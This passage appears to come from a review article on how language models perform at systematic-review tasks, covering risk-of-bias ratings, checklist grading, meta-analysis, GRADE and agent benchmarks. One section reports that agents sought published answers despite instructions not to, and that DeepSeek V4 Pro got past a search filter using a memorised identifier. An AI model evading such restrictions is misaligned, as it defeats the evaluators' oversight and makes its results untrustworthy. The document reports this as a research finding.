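|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation process | 3 | Could the people enrolling patients foresee the next assignment? |
| 2. Departures from the intended treatment | 7 | Did patients or staff know who was getting which treatment? |
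| 3. Missing outcome data | 4 | Does the trial have results for nearly everyone it randomised? |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | 5 | Did the people measuring the outcome know who had received what? |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | 3 | Did the researchers pick this result from several? |

The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information. Some questions apply only if an earlier one received a particular answer. For instance, if a trial has results for nearly everyone, the reviewer skips the other questions about missing data. Domain 2 has one version for reviews of the effect of assigning patients to a treatment and another for reviews of the effect of taking it as directed.

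A flowchart for each domain converts the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". Reviewers can override the flowchart if they give a reason. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five domain ratings, so one "high" rating makes the overall rating "high". Reviewers can also raise it to "high" when several domains have "some concerns".

### What the paper says and what only the registry shows

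Domain 5 shows how much of this a model can do from the paper alone. Suppose a trial of an antidepressant reports depression scores at six weeks. The reviewer has to answer three questions:

1. Did the researchers follow an analysis plan that they had finalised before seeing the results?
2. Did they probably choose this result, because of what it showed, from several scales or time points?
3. Did they probably choose it in the same way from several analyses of the data?

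The domain is high risk if the answer to the second or third question is "yes" or "probably yes". It is low risk if the answers to both of those questions are "no" or "probably no" and the answer to the first is "yes" or "probably yes". Every other combination gives "some concerns".

A model can find the scale, the time point and the registration number in the paper, but it has to infer whether the researchers left anything out. If the methods section mentions visits at six and twelve weeks and the results cover only six, the missing scores are suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. The registry entry could settle the matter by showing that the researchers had named the twelve-week score as their main outcome, and its dated versions would show whether they changed this before or after the trial ended. Without the registry or a protocol, a careful model will often have to answer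 "no information" to the first question, and can then rate the result no better than "some concerns". A reviewer who looked up the registry might correctly rate the same result low risk.

The four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested all failed to retrieve public protocols, even when told to and even after correctly identifying the registration number. They ran in web chats with no additional features turned on, so they may not have been able to search the web. To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the models' domain 5 ratings with the human reviewers' own wherever a protocol was missing. The best kappa for that domain then reached 0.96, as expected when many of the ratings were the reviewers' own. But ChatGPT o3's kappa for the overall rating stayed at about 0.05, and DeepSeek v3's rose only from 0.12 to 0.19, so most of the disagreement must have come from the other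 domains.

### Model ratings against published ratings

In 2024, Honghao Lai and colleagues reported that two language models made between 84.5% and 89.5% of risk-of-bias judgements correctly. Their study used a modified version of Cochrane's older tool, which depends mainly on finding explicit statements in the text, according to *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026). Gandhi and colleagues contrast this result with another 2024 study that used RoB 2, in which models given no special training had F1 scores of only 0.10 to 0.20.

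Nyrhi and colleagues compared the two tools in a preregistered study. They gave four models (o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3) 200 trials to rate. Cochrane reviewers had rated 100 of these with the older tool, and the other 100, from meta-analyses in four leading medical journals, had RoB 2 ratings. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the older tool but was at most 0.13 on RoB 2, where all four confidence intervals included zero. Nyrhi and colleagues did not check how the original reviewers had reached their ratings.

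o3, DeepSeek and Grok were much stricter than the reviewers. They identified 94% to 98% of the trials that reviewers had rated "some concerns" or "high", but mostly because they gave most trials one of those two ratings. Gemini identified only 47%.

Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, got apparently better results on a smaller sample. Between December 2024 and February 2025, they had o3-mini rate each of 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews twice. They counted "some concerns" and "high" as the same rating, which makes agreement easier. Across the five domains, the model matched the Cochrane authors' ratings 73.1% of the time in the first run and 75.9% in the second.

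These figures are less impressive than they sound because the Cochrane authors had rated 114 of the 145 domains low risk, so a tool that always answered "low" would have been right 78.6% of the time. Lai, Lin and Liu describe the model as better at confirming low risk than at detecting high risk, because its average specificity was higher than its sensitivity. But since far more domains were low risk, the model was still too strict more often than too lenient, by 48 times to 26 over the two runs. On the overall ratings, it was too strict nine times and too lenient once.

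In April and May 2025, Gandhi and colleagues had o3 rate 50 trials, each from a different meta-analysis, and had three people rate the same trials without seeing the published ratings. They then compared the ratings from the model, the three people and the original review authors with one another. The table shows their kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement, beside the results of Lai, Lin and Liu.

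| Domain | o3-mini correct, first and second run | Correct if every answer were "low" | Kappa, o3 and panel | Kappa, review authors and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | 62%, 62% | 76% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 2. Departures from treatment | 69%, 83% | 76% | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 3. Missing data | 79%, 76% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 4. Measurement | 86%, 90% | 86% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 5. Selective reporting | 69%, 69% | 72% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
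| Overall | 79%, 86% | not reported | 0.23 | 0.36 |

In three domains, o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the review authors did, although with 50 trials the confidence intervals overlap widely. It did worst on domain 2, where people also agree least.

o3 was again the strictest. It rated 34% of the trials high risk overall, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors. The panel rated 11 trials high risk, and the model and the review authors each found five of those. However, the model also rated 12 other trials high risk, and the review authors only one. The prompt may be partly to blame. It told the model to rely strictly on what the paper reported, while the panel looked up registry entries. The model could browse the web, but Gandhi and colleagues suspect that this instruction discouraged it from doing so.

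Agreement may be higher with a simpler questionnaire. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, tested four models in May 2025 on ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool with six items. The models' agreement with the consensus of three medical students, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are hard to compare with the RoB 2 results because the study covered only nine trials and its scoring gave 83% credit for a near miss, such as "probably low" instead of "probably high".

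OpenAI, Google and the other developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would match a reviewer. Current models may still make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Right answers, wrong rating

Most of o3-mini's errors were errors of judgement. Lai, Lin and Liu found that in 55 of the 74 disagreements, the model had found the same information as the Cochrane reviewers but drawn a different conclusion. One paper, for example, described randomisation as "centralized". The reviewers inferred that staff at the hospitals could not have known the next assignment, and rated the domain low risk. The model looked for a phrase like "allocation concealment", did not find one and answered "some concerns".

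Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, report similar mistakes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested on 40 trials in 2024. According to one paper, a psychologist had generated the assignments with Excel's random-number function. Claude quoted the sentence describing this, then answered that there was no information on how the researchers had randomised people. In other papers, it miscounted the patients who had been randomised or had finished the trial, so it also got the later questions about missing data wrong.

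Even so, Claude answered an average of 83% of the signalling questions correctly. Some of its worst domain ratings came from not following the RoB 2 flowchart. In trials where the question was the effect of taking the treatment as directed, Claude's direct ratings of domain 2 matched those of the researchers' own reviewers 55% of the time. When the researchers fed its answers to the signalling questions through the flowchart, the match rose to 95%. The reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so a tool that always answered "high" would also have scored 95%. The gain is still good evidence that Claude's direct ratings often contradicted its own answers.

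Newer models also give ratings that don't follow from their answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, checked ten models for this using 626 RoB 2 assessments. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about which questions to skip 98.9% of the time, and its overall rating matched its domain ratings 99.6% of the time. But only 45% of its assessments were consistent from the first answer to the overall rating. Most of the inconsistency was in domain 2, where its rating followed from its answers 58% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% in the other domains. For GPT 5.1, the domain 2 figure was 48%.

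An inconsistent rating isn't always wrong, since RoB 2 lets people override the flowchart. Published ratings are occasionally inconsistent too. In the data Gandhi and colleagues published, the original authors rated two of the 50 trials low risk overall despite rating one "high" and the other "some concerns" in a domain, which o3 never did.

Using ordinary software instead of the model to apply the flowcharts removes errors of logic. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a system in which the model proposes an answer to each signalling question, the reviewer checks it, and the software calculates the ratings. The software can't correct a wrong answer, so the reviewer's check is still essential.

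Huang, Tang and colleagues also tested whether models could point to the right evidence, using trials rated with the older Cochrane tool. They called a correct rating a "blind guess" if the model's quotation did not closely match the experts', and up to 48% of a model's ratings were blind guesses by this definition. The label is too harsh, because a paper may describe its randomisation in two places and the model may have quoted the other one. It is more worrying that the models gave the wrong rating 19% to 40% of the time even when they quoted the same passage as the experts. A reviewer who checks only that the quotation is real will miss these errors.

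### Two checklists for finished reviews

PRISMA and AMSTAR 2 are both checklists for systematic reviews, but they assess different things. PRISMA covers how completely the authors reported what they did. Its 2020 version has 27 items, some with several parts, and a separate 12-item list for the abstract. A review in which one person screened everything can meet the screening item by reporting that fact.

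AMSTAR 2 covers how well the authors did the work. It has 16 items, and *Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes of Calcium-Silicate-Based Materials in Primary-Tooth Pulpotomy*, a dental review that used the tool, lists the seven that count as critical:

- a protocol written before the review began
- a comprehensive search
- a list of excluded studies, with reasons
- an assessment of the included studies' risk of bias
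- suitable statistical methods for any meta-analysis
- attention to risk of bias when interpreting the results
- a check for publication bias

The tool produces no total score. According to *Evidence of Workplace Interventions*, which also used it, a review with one critical flaw is rated "low" confidence and a review with more than one is rated "critically low", regardless of its other strengths. Several minor weaknesses lower the rating only to "moderate".

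One wrong answer on a critical item can therefore change the result. If errors are unrelated, a rater who is right on 89% of items has a 44% chance of getting all seven critical items right, and a rater who is right on 74% has a 12% chance.

### Models as graders of reviews

In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues (2024) had five models from 2023 and 2024 grade 112 reviews of children's surgery, using earlier versions of the PRISMA and AMSTAR checklists. Two surgeons had already graded the same reviews and agreed on final grades. A single surgeon matched these agreed grades on 89% of items for each checklist. Claude 3 Opus, the best model overall, matched them on 70% of PRISMA items and 74% of AMSTAR items.

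The comparison favours the surgeons because each helped decide the consensus used to score them. Where their initial answers agreed, both were almost certain to be marked correct. An outside surgeon would probably have scored lower, though perhaps not as low as the models.

*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on the current version of PRISMA. Including the checklist in the prompt made the biggest difference, raising average accuracy from 45% to about 79% regardless of the checklist's format. On ten rehabilitation reviews, accuracy ranged from 68.5% for GPT-4o to 83.0% for Grok-4 Fast, with Gemini 3 Pro at 81.3% and GPT-5.1 at 80.2%.

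Models with similar accuracy can make very different errors. A journal editor using such a tool wants to know what the authors left out, so the important figure is specificity, here the share of missing items that the model identified. In an earlier round on ten emergency medicine reviews, GPT-5 identified 86% of the missing items but also wrongly marked 23% of the present items as missing. GPT-4o marked nearly everything as present and identified only 34% of the missing items.

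The researchers then ran Qwen3-Max on all 120 rehabilitation reviews. It correctly identified 95% of the reported items and 49% of the missing ones. Human raters found that 68 reviews did not properly define the outcomes they looked for, but Qwen3-Max marked all 68 as defining them properly. It also marked every missing item in 13 other categories as reported. The model may have counted any mention of a topic as adequate, where the raters wanted a full description. If so, adding examples of inadequate reporting to the prompt might help more than using a better model.

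*Can Agents Judge Systematic Reviews Like Humans?* (Mushtaq, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower test than its title suggests. Separate GPT-4.1 agents each scored one PRISMA item from 0 to 5, and the researchers compared the scores with those of three experts on five reviews, only one of them medical. They report 84% agreement, calculated as 100% minus the average difference as a percentage of the five-point scale, so the scores differed by an average of 0.8 points. A system that was wrong by exactly one point on every item would get 80% without ever matching the experts. PRISMA also covers only reporting, so even perfect agreement would not show that the agents could tell a sound review from a misleading one.

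None of these three tests used AMSTAR 2, but reviewers already rely on models to apply it. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* used Claude Sonnet 4 to extract the data and make the AMSTAR 2 ratings in a single step. Some AMSTAR 2 items are difficult for a model that sees only the paper. A rater needs to know which databases cover the subject to judge whether a search was comprehensive, and needs to read the protocol to judge whether the review followed it.

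### Calling in a second person only for disagreements

Woelfle and colleagues got their best results by combining a person with a model. The person and the model rate every item separately, and the team accepts the rating when their answers match. A second person rates only the items on which they differ. This replaces the usual arrangement, in which two people rate everything.

They also tried the design on PRECIS-2, a tool for judging how closely a trial resembles ordinary medical practice. The table gives the most accurate pairing they highlight for each tool.

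| Tool | One person alone | Best model alone | Items on which person and model agreed | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 70% | 65% (Claude 2) | 96% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 74% | 70% (Claude 3 Opus) | 95% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 55% | 29% (GPT-3.5) | 86% |

With AMSTAR, the first surgeon and Claude 3 Opus agreed on 837 of 1,199 items, and 39 of the shared answers were wrong. If the second person rated all the other items correctly, about 3% of the final answers would be wrong, compared with 11% for one surgeon alone. The second person would rate only 30% of the items, but would save less than 70% of their time because they would still have to read much of the paper to rate them.

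A fairly poor model can still be useful in this design if it seldom makes the same mistakes as the person. GPT-3.5 matched the consensus on only 53% of AMSTAR items, but when it agreed with the surgeon, their shared answer was right 96% of the time. The drawback is that they disagreed on 52% of items.

The design saves much less work on risk-of-bias ratings. In the data from Gandhi and colleagues, o3 and the original review authors gave the same overall rating for 18 of the 50 trials, so a second reviewer would have had to rate the other 32. The panel disagreed with five of the 18 shared ratings, including one trial that it rated high risk and that both o3 and the review authors had rated low.

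Letting the model pick out the trials that need no further attention would also be risky. o3 rated 12 trials low risk, but the panel agreed on only seven and rated two of the other five high risk.

Review teams have begun to use versions of this design anyway. In *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, one reviewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each study separately, and the reviewer then re-examined the ratings on which they differed. This takes less work than bringing in a second person, but the reviewer may be reluctant to overrule their own first answer. *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* had four AI systems rate each trial and used Claude Opus 4.5 to merge the results before people reviewed them. It did not calculate how often the four had agreed. Showing the reviewers the original ratings would have been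 better, because they could then have looked most carefully where the systems disagreed.

### Whether to aim for agreement with experts

A model's score can depend heavily on which experts it is compared with. Huang, Lai and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings with those in the Cochrane reviews and with those of their own three reviewers. On selective reporting, Claude agreed with their reviewers 94% of the time and with Cochrane 74%. Their reviewers and Cochrane agreed with each other 78% of the time. Their reviewers had read only the main text of each paper, as Claude had, while the Cochrane teams could also have used appendices and protocols. Some Cochrane teams had also made generous assumptions. One accepted that a trial had concealed its assignments, on the grounds that the investigator was experienced and had probably left out the details to save space.

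Neither set of ratings is obviously right. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that review authors may also have a reason to be lenient, because better ratings make their conclusions look stronger. A model that matched published ratings perfectly would reproduce any such leniency.

This hardly matters for some signalling questions, because they have a correct answer that anyone can check, such as whether a trial has results for 95% of its patients. A tool should get these right regardless of the answers in the published review. Other questions depend on a rule, such as one for how much missing data is too much. For these, the review team's written rule is a better target. The team can give the model the same instructions as its reviewers and check whether the model follows them.

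A model can be consistently wrong, although developers sometimes present consistency as an advantage of models over people. o3-mini was most consistent on randomisation, with a kappa of 0.86 between its two runs, but it was also least accurate there, with nine false alarms and two missed problems in each run. In the tests by Woelfle and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the same PRISMA answer twice for 94% of items but matched the consensus on 63%. Consistency is still useful, because if a model is always too strict about the same thing, a team can correct it by changing one instruction. That doesn't work if the model's answers vary at random, and on RoB 2 the models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested had kappas of only 0.34 to 0.52 between their own repeated answers.

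A risk-of-bias rating is meant to identify results that are likely to be wrong, and agreement with experts is only indirect evidence that it does. A more direct test would be to check, within meta-analyses, whether the trials a model rates high risk report larger benefits than those it rates low risk. The meta-analyses would need to include many trials, because high-risk trials also tend to differ in size and in the patients they enrol. If the model's ratings separated exaggerated results from sound ones better than the experts' ratings did, its low kappa with the experts would be evidence for the model. An easier test would be to edit trial reports, for example by deleting the sentence on allocation concealment or adding a large number of dropouts, and see whether the model changes its rating only in the relevant domain.

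## Combining results, rating certainty and drawing conclusions

Once reviewers have extracted the results and judged each trial's risk of bias, they have to work out what the trials show together. Ordinary statistics software can calculate the combined result almost instantly. Reviewers also have to judge whether the trials are similar enough to combine, how far to trust the result, and how to word it. Language models can write the code for the calculation, but in tests they have often got these judgements wrong.

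### Pooling the results of two trials

The standard method is inverse-variance pooling. Each trial gets a weight, w, equal to one divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard error (SE):

w = 1 / SE²

The pooled result is the weighted average of the trials' results, y, and its standard error depends on the total weight:

pooled result = Σ(w × y) / Σw

standard error = 1 / √Σw

When trials are weighted by the inverse of their variance, a trial with half the standard error of another counts four times as much, so confusing a standard error with a standard deviation badly distorts the pooled result.

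*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a small example from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two trials, one in India and one in Bangladesh, followed 168,540 people for two years and compared cholera cases in people given two doses of the vaccine Shanchol with cases in a control group. The result is a risk ratio, the risk in the vaccinated group divided by the risk in the control group. Reviewers pool the logarithms of risk ratios, because on that scale halving a risk and doubling it are equally far from no effect.

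| Trial | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Log risk ratio | SE | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.24 (0.19–0.30) | −1.43 | 0.11 | 82.6 (65%) | 2.95 (51%) |
| Bangladesh | 0.55 (0.41–0.74) | −0.60 | 0.15 | 44.4 (35%) | 2.86 (49%) |

In a fixed-effect analysis, the pooled log risk ratio is (82.6 × −1.43 + 44.4 × −0.60) / 127.0 = −1.14. This converts to a risk ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.38), or 68% fewer cases. The interval is suspiciously narrow, since the results of both trials fall outside it.

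The two trials clearly differ by more than chance would explain. The usual test statistic, Q, adds up each trial's squared distance from the pooled result, multiplied by the trial's weight. For two trials that differ only by chance, Q should be about 1, and here it is 19.9. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between the trials, is (19.9 − 1) / 19.9 = 95%.

The Cochrane reviewers therefore used a random-effects analysis, which adds an estimate of the variance between trials (0.33 here) to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights. This gives the two trials almost equal weight and a risk ratio of 0.36, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.81. That interval may still be too narrow, because two trials are too few to estimate how much results vary. The Hartung–Knapp method, which allows for this uncertainty, gives an interval of 0.002 to 70. All three calculations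 are correct, and the reviewers have to choose between them.

### Writing the code or stating the answer

A language model can help pool results by writing code that ordinary software then runs. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026, final version) describe a 2024 study by Reason and colleagues in which models extracted numbers from abstracts and wrote working meta-analysis code. They call the results encouraging but note that the study included only four case studies.

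Claude Opus 4.6 helped write the statistical code for *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults*, a 2026 review of drugs that doctors give before inserting a breathing tube, and the first author checked the code. The review was a network meta-analysis, which can compare two drugs by using trials of each against a third. Seven trials compared etomidate with ketamine directly, but the comparison of etomidate with propofol relied entirely on trials of each against ketamine.

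Code can run without errors and still be wrong, for example if it averages risk ratios without first taking their logarithms. But a person can check the code by reading it, or by running it on a published meta-analysis, such as the cholera one, and comparing the results.

A model can also skip the calculation and state an overall finding from the abstracts. This leaves no weights to inspect, and the model may just count how many trials found an effect. Polzak and colleagues give an example with three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths, so the model answered "no difference". The reviewers pooled the trials and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). If the three trials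 had been equally large and had each found a ratio of 1.21, each would have had an interval of about 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1 (no difference) even though the pooled interval does not.

The model had summarised the trials accurately. Synthesising them also requires deciding whether they should be combined and how robust the combined result is. Different choices changed the conclusion about rhBMP-2 and the pooled result for magnesium after a heart attack. Reviewers normally test how much their choices matter by repeating the analysis with another method, or without the trials at high risk of bias. A model can run these analyses quickly, but deciding which ones matter takes knowledge of the disease and the treatment. Guidance on review methods advises against leaving the synthesis to a language model.

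### GRADE and attempts to automate it

Reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and each of the five concerns can lower the rating by one or two levels, as *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* explains.

| Concern | What the reviewers ask | In the cholera example |
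|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the trials have distorted the result? | Depends on the ratings of the two trials |
| Inconsistency | Do the trials disagree by more than chance? | Yes, I² is 95% |
| Indirectness | Did the trials study the people, treatments and outcomes in the question? | Yes for people living where cholera is common, less clearly for travellers |
| Imprecision | Does the interval include effects that would lead to different decisions? | It runs from 84% fewer cases to 19% fewer |
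| Publication bias | Are unfavourable results likely to be missing? | Two trials are too few for a statistical test |

The Cochrane reviewers rated this evidence "moderate", one level below the top, presumably because the trials disagreed. Another team could reasonably have lowered the rating twice, once for inconsistency and once for imprecision.

Software can calculate I² and the confidence interval, but someone must decide how small a benefit would still justify vaccination. Hartling and colleagues found that reviewers agreed poorly on precision when they had not set such a threshold. Errors from earlier steps would also affect a GRADE tool's ratings. Certainty will be rated lower if a model judges too many trials to be at high risk of bias, and it can be rated higher if the search misses trials, as happened with the AI search tools in the mometasone review.

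In the intubation review, Claude extracted the data and drafted the risk-of-bias ratings, but people rated the certainty of the evidence using CINeMA, a framework for network meta-analyses that resembles GRADE.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether 22 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters can rate the strength of the evidence for a medical claim. When asked to place claims on a four-level scale, the models did no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier that used the models' internal activations had a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the classifier relied largely on wording and did not work across different grading systems.

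This is weak evidence about whether a model could apply GRADE. The models were given a single sentence without the trials behind it, which is too little for even an expert to apply GRADE. Also, about 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, where the "grade" was the trial's rank on an automatic risk-of-bias score. A proper test would give the model the pooled results, the risk-of-bias ratings and the team's thresholds, and compare its reasons for lowering certainty with those of two independent raters. Published ratings would be a poor reference standard. The acupuncture team re-rated every outcome in the reviews it covered because earlier reviewers had applied GRADE with varying strictness.

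### MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues built a set of 284 questions called MedEvidence to see whether models reach the same findings as reviewers when given the same studies. The questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews published between January 2014 and April 2024. Three people with one to five years of graduate education wrote them in four steps:

1. They found a statement in the review's abstract that compared a treatment with a control.
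2. They turned it into a question, such as whether the risk of cholera is higher, lower or the same with the vaccine. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". They counted "may reduce" as "lower", and dropped findings where the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it.
3. They collected the studies behind the statement, 329 in all. They had the full text of 114 and only the abstract of the rest.
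4. They kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

They then tested 25 models in 2025, ranging from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. These included GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek V3 and R1, several Llama and Qwen models, and medical models from the HuatuoGPT and OpenBioLLM families. Each model had to explain its reasoning and then pick one of the five answers.

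DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the review on 62.4% of questions (95% confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5), followed by GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Without the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4%, so it was not just recalling the reviews. Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each question averaged 71.7%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lag behind experts, which is probably true, but each clinician answered only 20 questions. Even if all 60 answers were independent, the clinicians' true average could be from about 59% to 82%.

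Accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. The best models usually did better with full texts than with abstracts alone, while many of the weakest did worse. Within a model family, accuracy improved a lot from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters but little beyond that. Models trained to reason at length did not consistently outperform other models.

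Medical fine-tuning (further training on medical material) never improved a model's score and usually lowered it. Much of the drop seems to have come from models getting worse at handling long papers and answer formats. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B matched Llama 3.1 70B, the general model it was built on, at 60.0% on questions that used only abstracts, but scored 3.2% to Llama's 38.1% on questions that used only full texts. The smaller OpenBioLLM model scored zero because it never answered in the required format.

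All the models did badly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and they often chose "no difference" instead. One question was about a trial of daily COVID-19 testing for pupils who would otherwise have had to isolate. The reviewers were uncertain about the effect of testing on infections because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full text but mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". It also used the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

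Telling the models to assess each study's design and level of evidence did not fix this, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. The instructions ranked studies mainly by type, such as trial or case report, so they would not have helped with a randomised trial with missing data.

Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study individually agreed with the review, and on 41% when none did. They take this as a sign that models can't weigh conflicting evidence. But they used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed, so the comparison is partly circular. For a question with one study, "agreement" just means the model had already answered correctly from that study. The failures on uncertain evidence are better support for their claim that models lack scepticism.

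### When the review is the answer key

A model that disagrees with a review isn't always wrong. The MedEvidence reviewers could read full reports and write to the trials' authors, but the models had only an abstract for most studies. An abstract seldom mentions the missing data or unblinded assessors that made the reviewers doubtful. Whether a result counts as "no difference" or "uncertain effect" also depends partly on how a review team words its findings. Agreement among the three clinicians had a kappa of only 0.43, although for every question at least one of them matched the review.

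The expert review used to check a model may itself be wrong or out of date. According to its developers, otto-SR changed the results of some Cochrane reviews when it updated them. A model that noticed a reviewer's mistake would lose marks on MedEvidence. Researchers could avoid this by testing models on fictional trial reports, written with a known true effect and planted flaws that should make a sceptical model less certain.

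A model may also have learned the review's conclusion during training. In September 2025, Wang and Chen reported that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 correctly answered 60% to 70% of questions from systematic reviews and narrative guidelines, and were more accurate on reviews that were cited more often. These reviews probably appear more often in training data, though they may also have clearer answers.

### Newer models writing conclusions

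*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. An agent gets the question from a Cochrane review, searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. The test set, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026. The researchers scored the first group of agents on 268 reviews published after the end of January 2025, to limit what the models could know from training.

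A language model splits each conclusion into individual facts, and another compares them with the review. Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion includes. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, and it is reduced further if any of those facts contradict the review. F1 combines recall and precision.

The researchers ran the agents with and without a filter that hides Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review in question.

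| Model | Access | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Unfiltered web | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| o3-deep-research | Filtered web | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | No web | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.1 | Filtered web | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Filtered web, September 2026 | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Filtered web, September 2026 | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 |
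| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Filtered web, September 2026 | 0.300 | 0.372 | 0.299 |

Much of o3-deep-research's score with unfiltered web access came from finding the published answer. Agents looked for the published reviews even when told not to, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got past the filter by using a memorised identifier to request a review from another database. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower with filtered web access than with no web access, so searching for the studies did not improve its conclusions overall.

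The September scores come from up to 185 newer reviews, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier scores. GPT-6.1 Sol still did clearly better than the other six models in that round, none of which scored above 0.324.

An F1 of 0.411 reflects unsupported facts as well as wrong ones, so it does not mean that 59% of the conclusion is wrong. GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per conclusion, compared with the reviewers' 11 or so. The judging model checks facts against the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it marks a true fact as unsupported if it appears only in the full review or another source. With the filter on, about two thirds of GPT-5.1's facts were unsupported, but only 4.5% contradicted the review. Because its conclusions were so long, 81% of them still contained at least one contradiction.

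There is no human score to compare with. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, but that only shows that the scoring works. A second team of experts answering the same question would score lower, perhaps much lower. Even the two doctors who checked the scoring often disagreed about whether a review supported a given fact (kappa 0.52).

Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of agents at work and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of search or source selection in 6. The agents presented very uncertain evidence as firmer than it was, a weakness that Polzak and colleagues also found in older models. The agents also gave effect sizes that were in none of their sources. In other work, models reversed the direction of a treatment's effect.

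### Writing the whole paper

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues asked six chatbots to carry out the steps of a review and write the paper. They compared the results with their own published review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. They tested five of the chatbots in February 2025 and all six in April, and deliberately kept the prompts simple to imitate researchers with no training in prompting.

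In April, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 of the review's 18 studies, more than any other model, and DeepSeek R1 extracted 93% of the data entries correctly. Grok could not be tested on extraction because it found the published review online and copied its table.

For the writing test, the researchers gave each model the 18 studies and the finished tables and figures, so the models only had to describe and interpret the results, without pooling them. Five raters compared each section with the published paper and called it appropriate if at least 70% matched. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with every section rated "partially appropriate", and was the only model to include a list of references. The raters judged most of the other models' methods, results and discussion sections "inappropriate". Each draft took about five minutes, while the human paper took about 30 hours.

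Some details of the published results are unreliable. According to the text, five of six titles were appropriate in April, but the table shows two. Claude's draft, the longest, supposedly had 4,252 words, exactly as many as the human paper, but the text describes all the drafts as much shorter than that paper.

The raters also judged the drafts against a paper that some of them had written, so a model could lose marks for a sensible but different interpretation. A fairer test would mix the drafts with papers by other human teams and hide who wrote each one. In this test, chatbots from early 2025, given simple prompts, could not write an acceptable review paper even from finished results. This is poor evidence about current models, especially when a team gives the model the PRISMA checklist and asks for one section at a time.

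## Agent systems that carry out a whole review

Since 2025, several teams have combined the separate tasks of a review into systems that start from a question or a set of search results and produce extracted data, a meta-analysis or a draft paper. One team announced that its system, otto-SR, had outperformed people and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. Other teams have published tests of AgentSLR, LUMEN and ReviewPilot. The PARIS team has not yet compared its system with human reviewers.

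### How otto-SR works

Christian Cao of the University of Toronto leads the otto-SR team, and had earlier worked with Sang on the step-by-step screening prompts described above. The project's web page, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, gives the sequence:

1. A user uploads the records from a database search.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs into structured text.
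3. GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and then the full texts.
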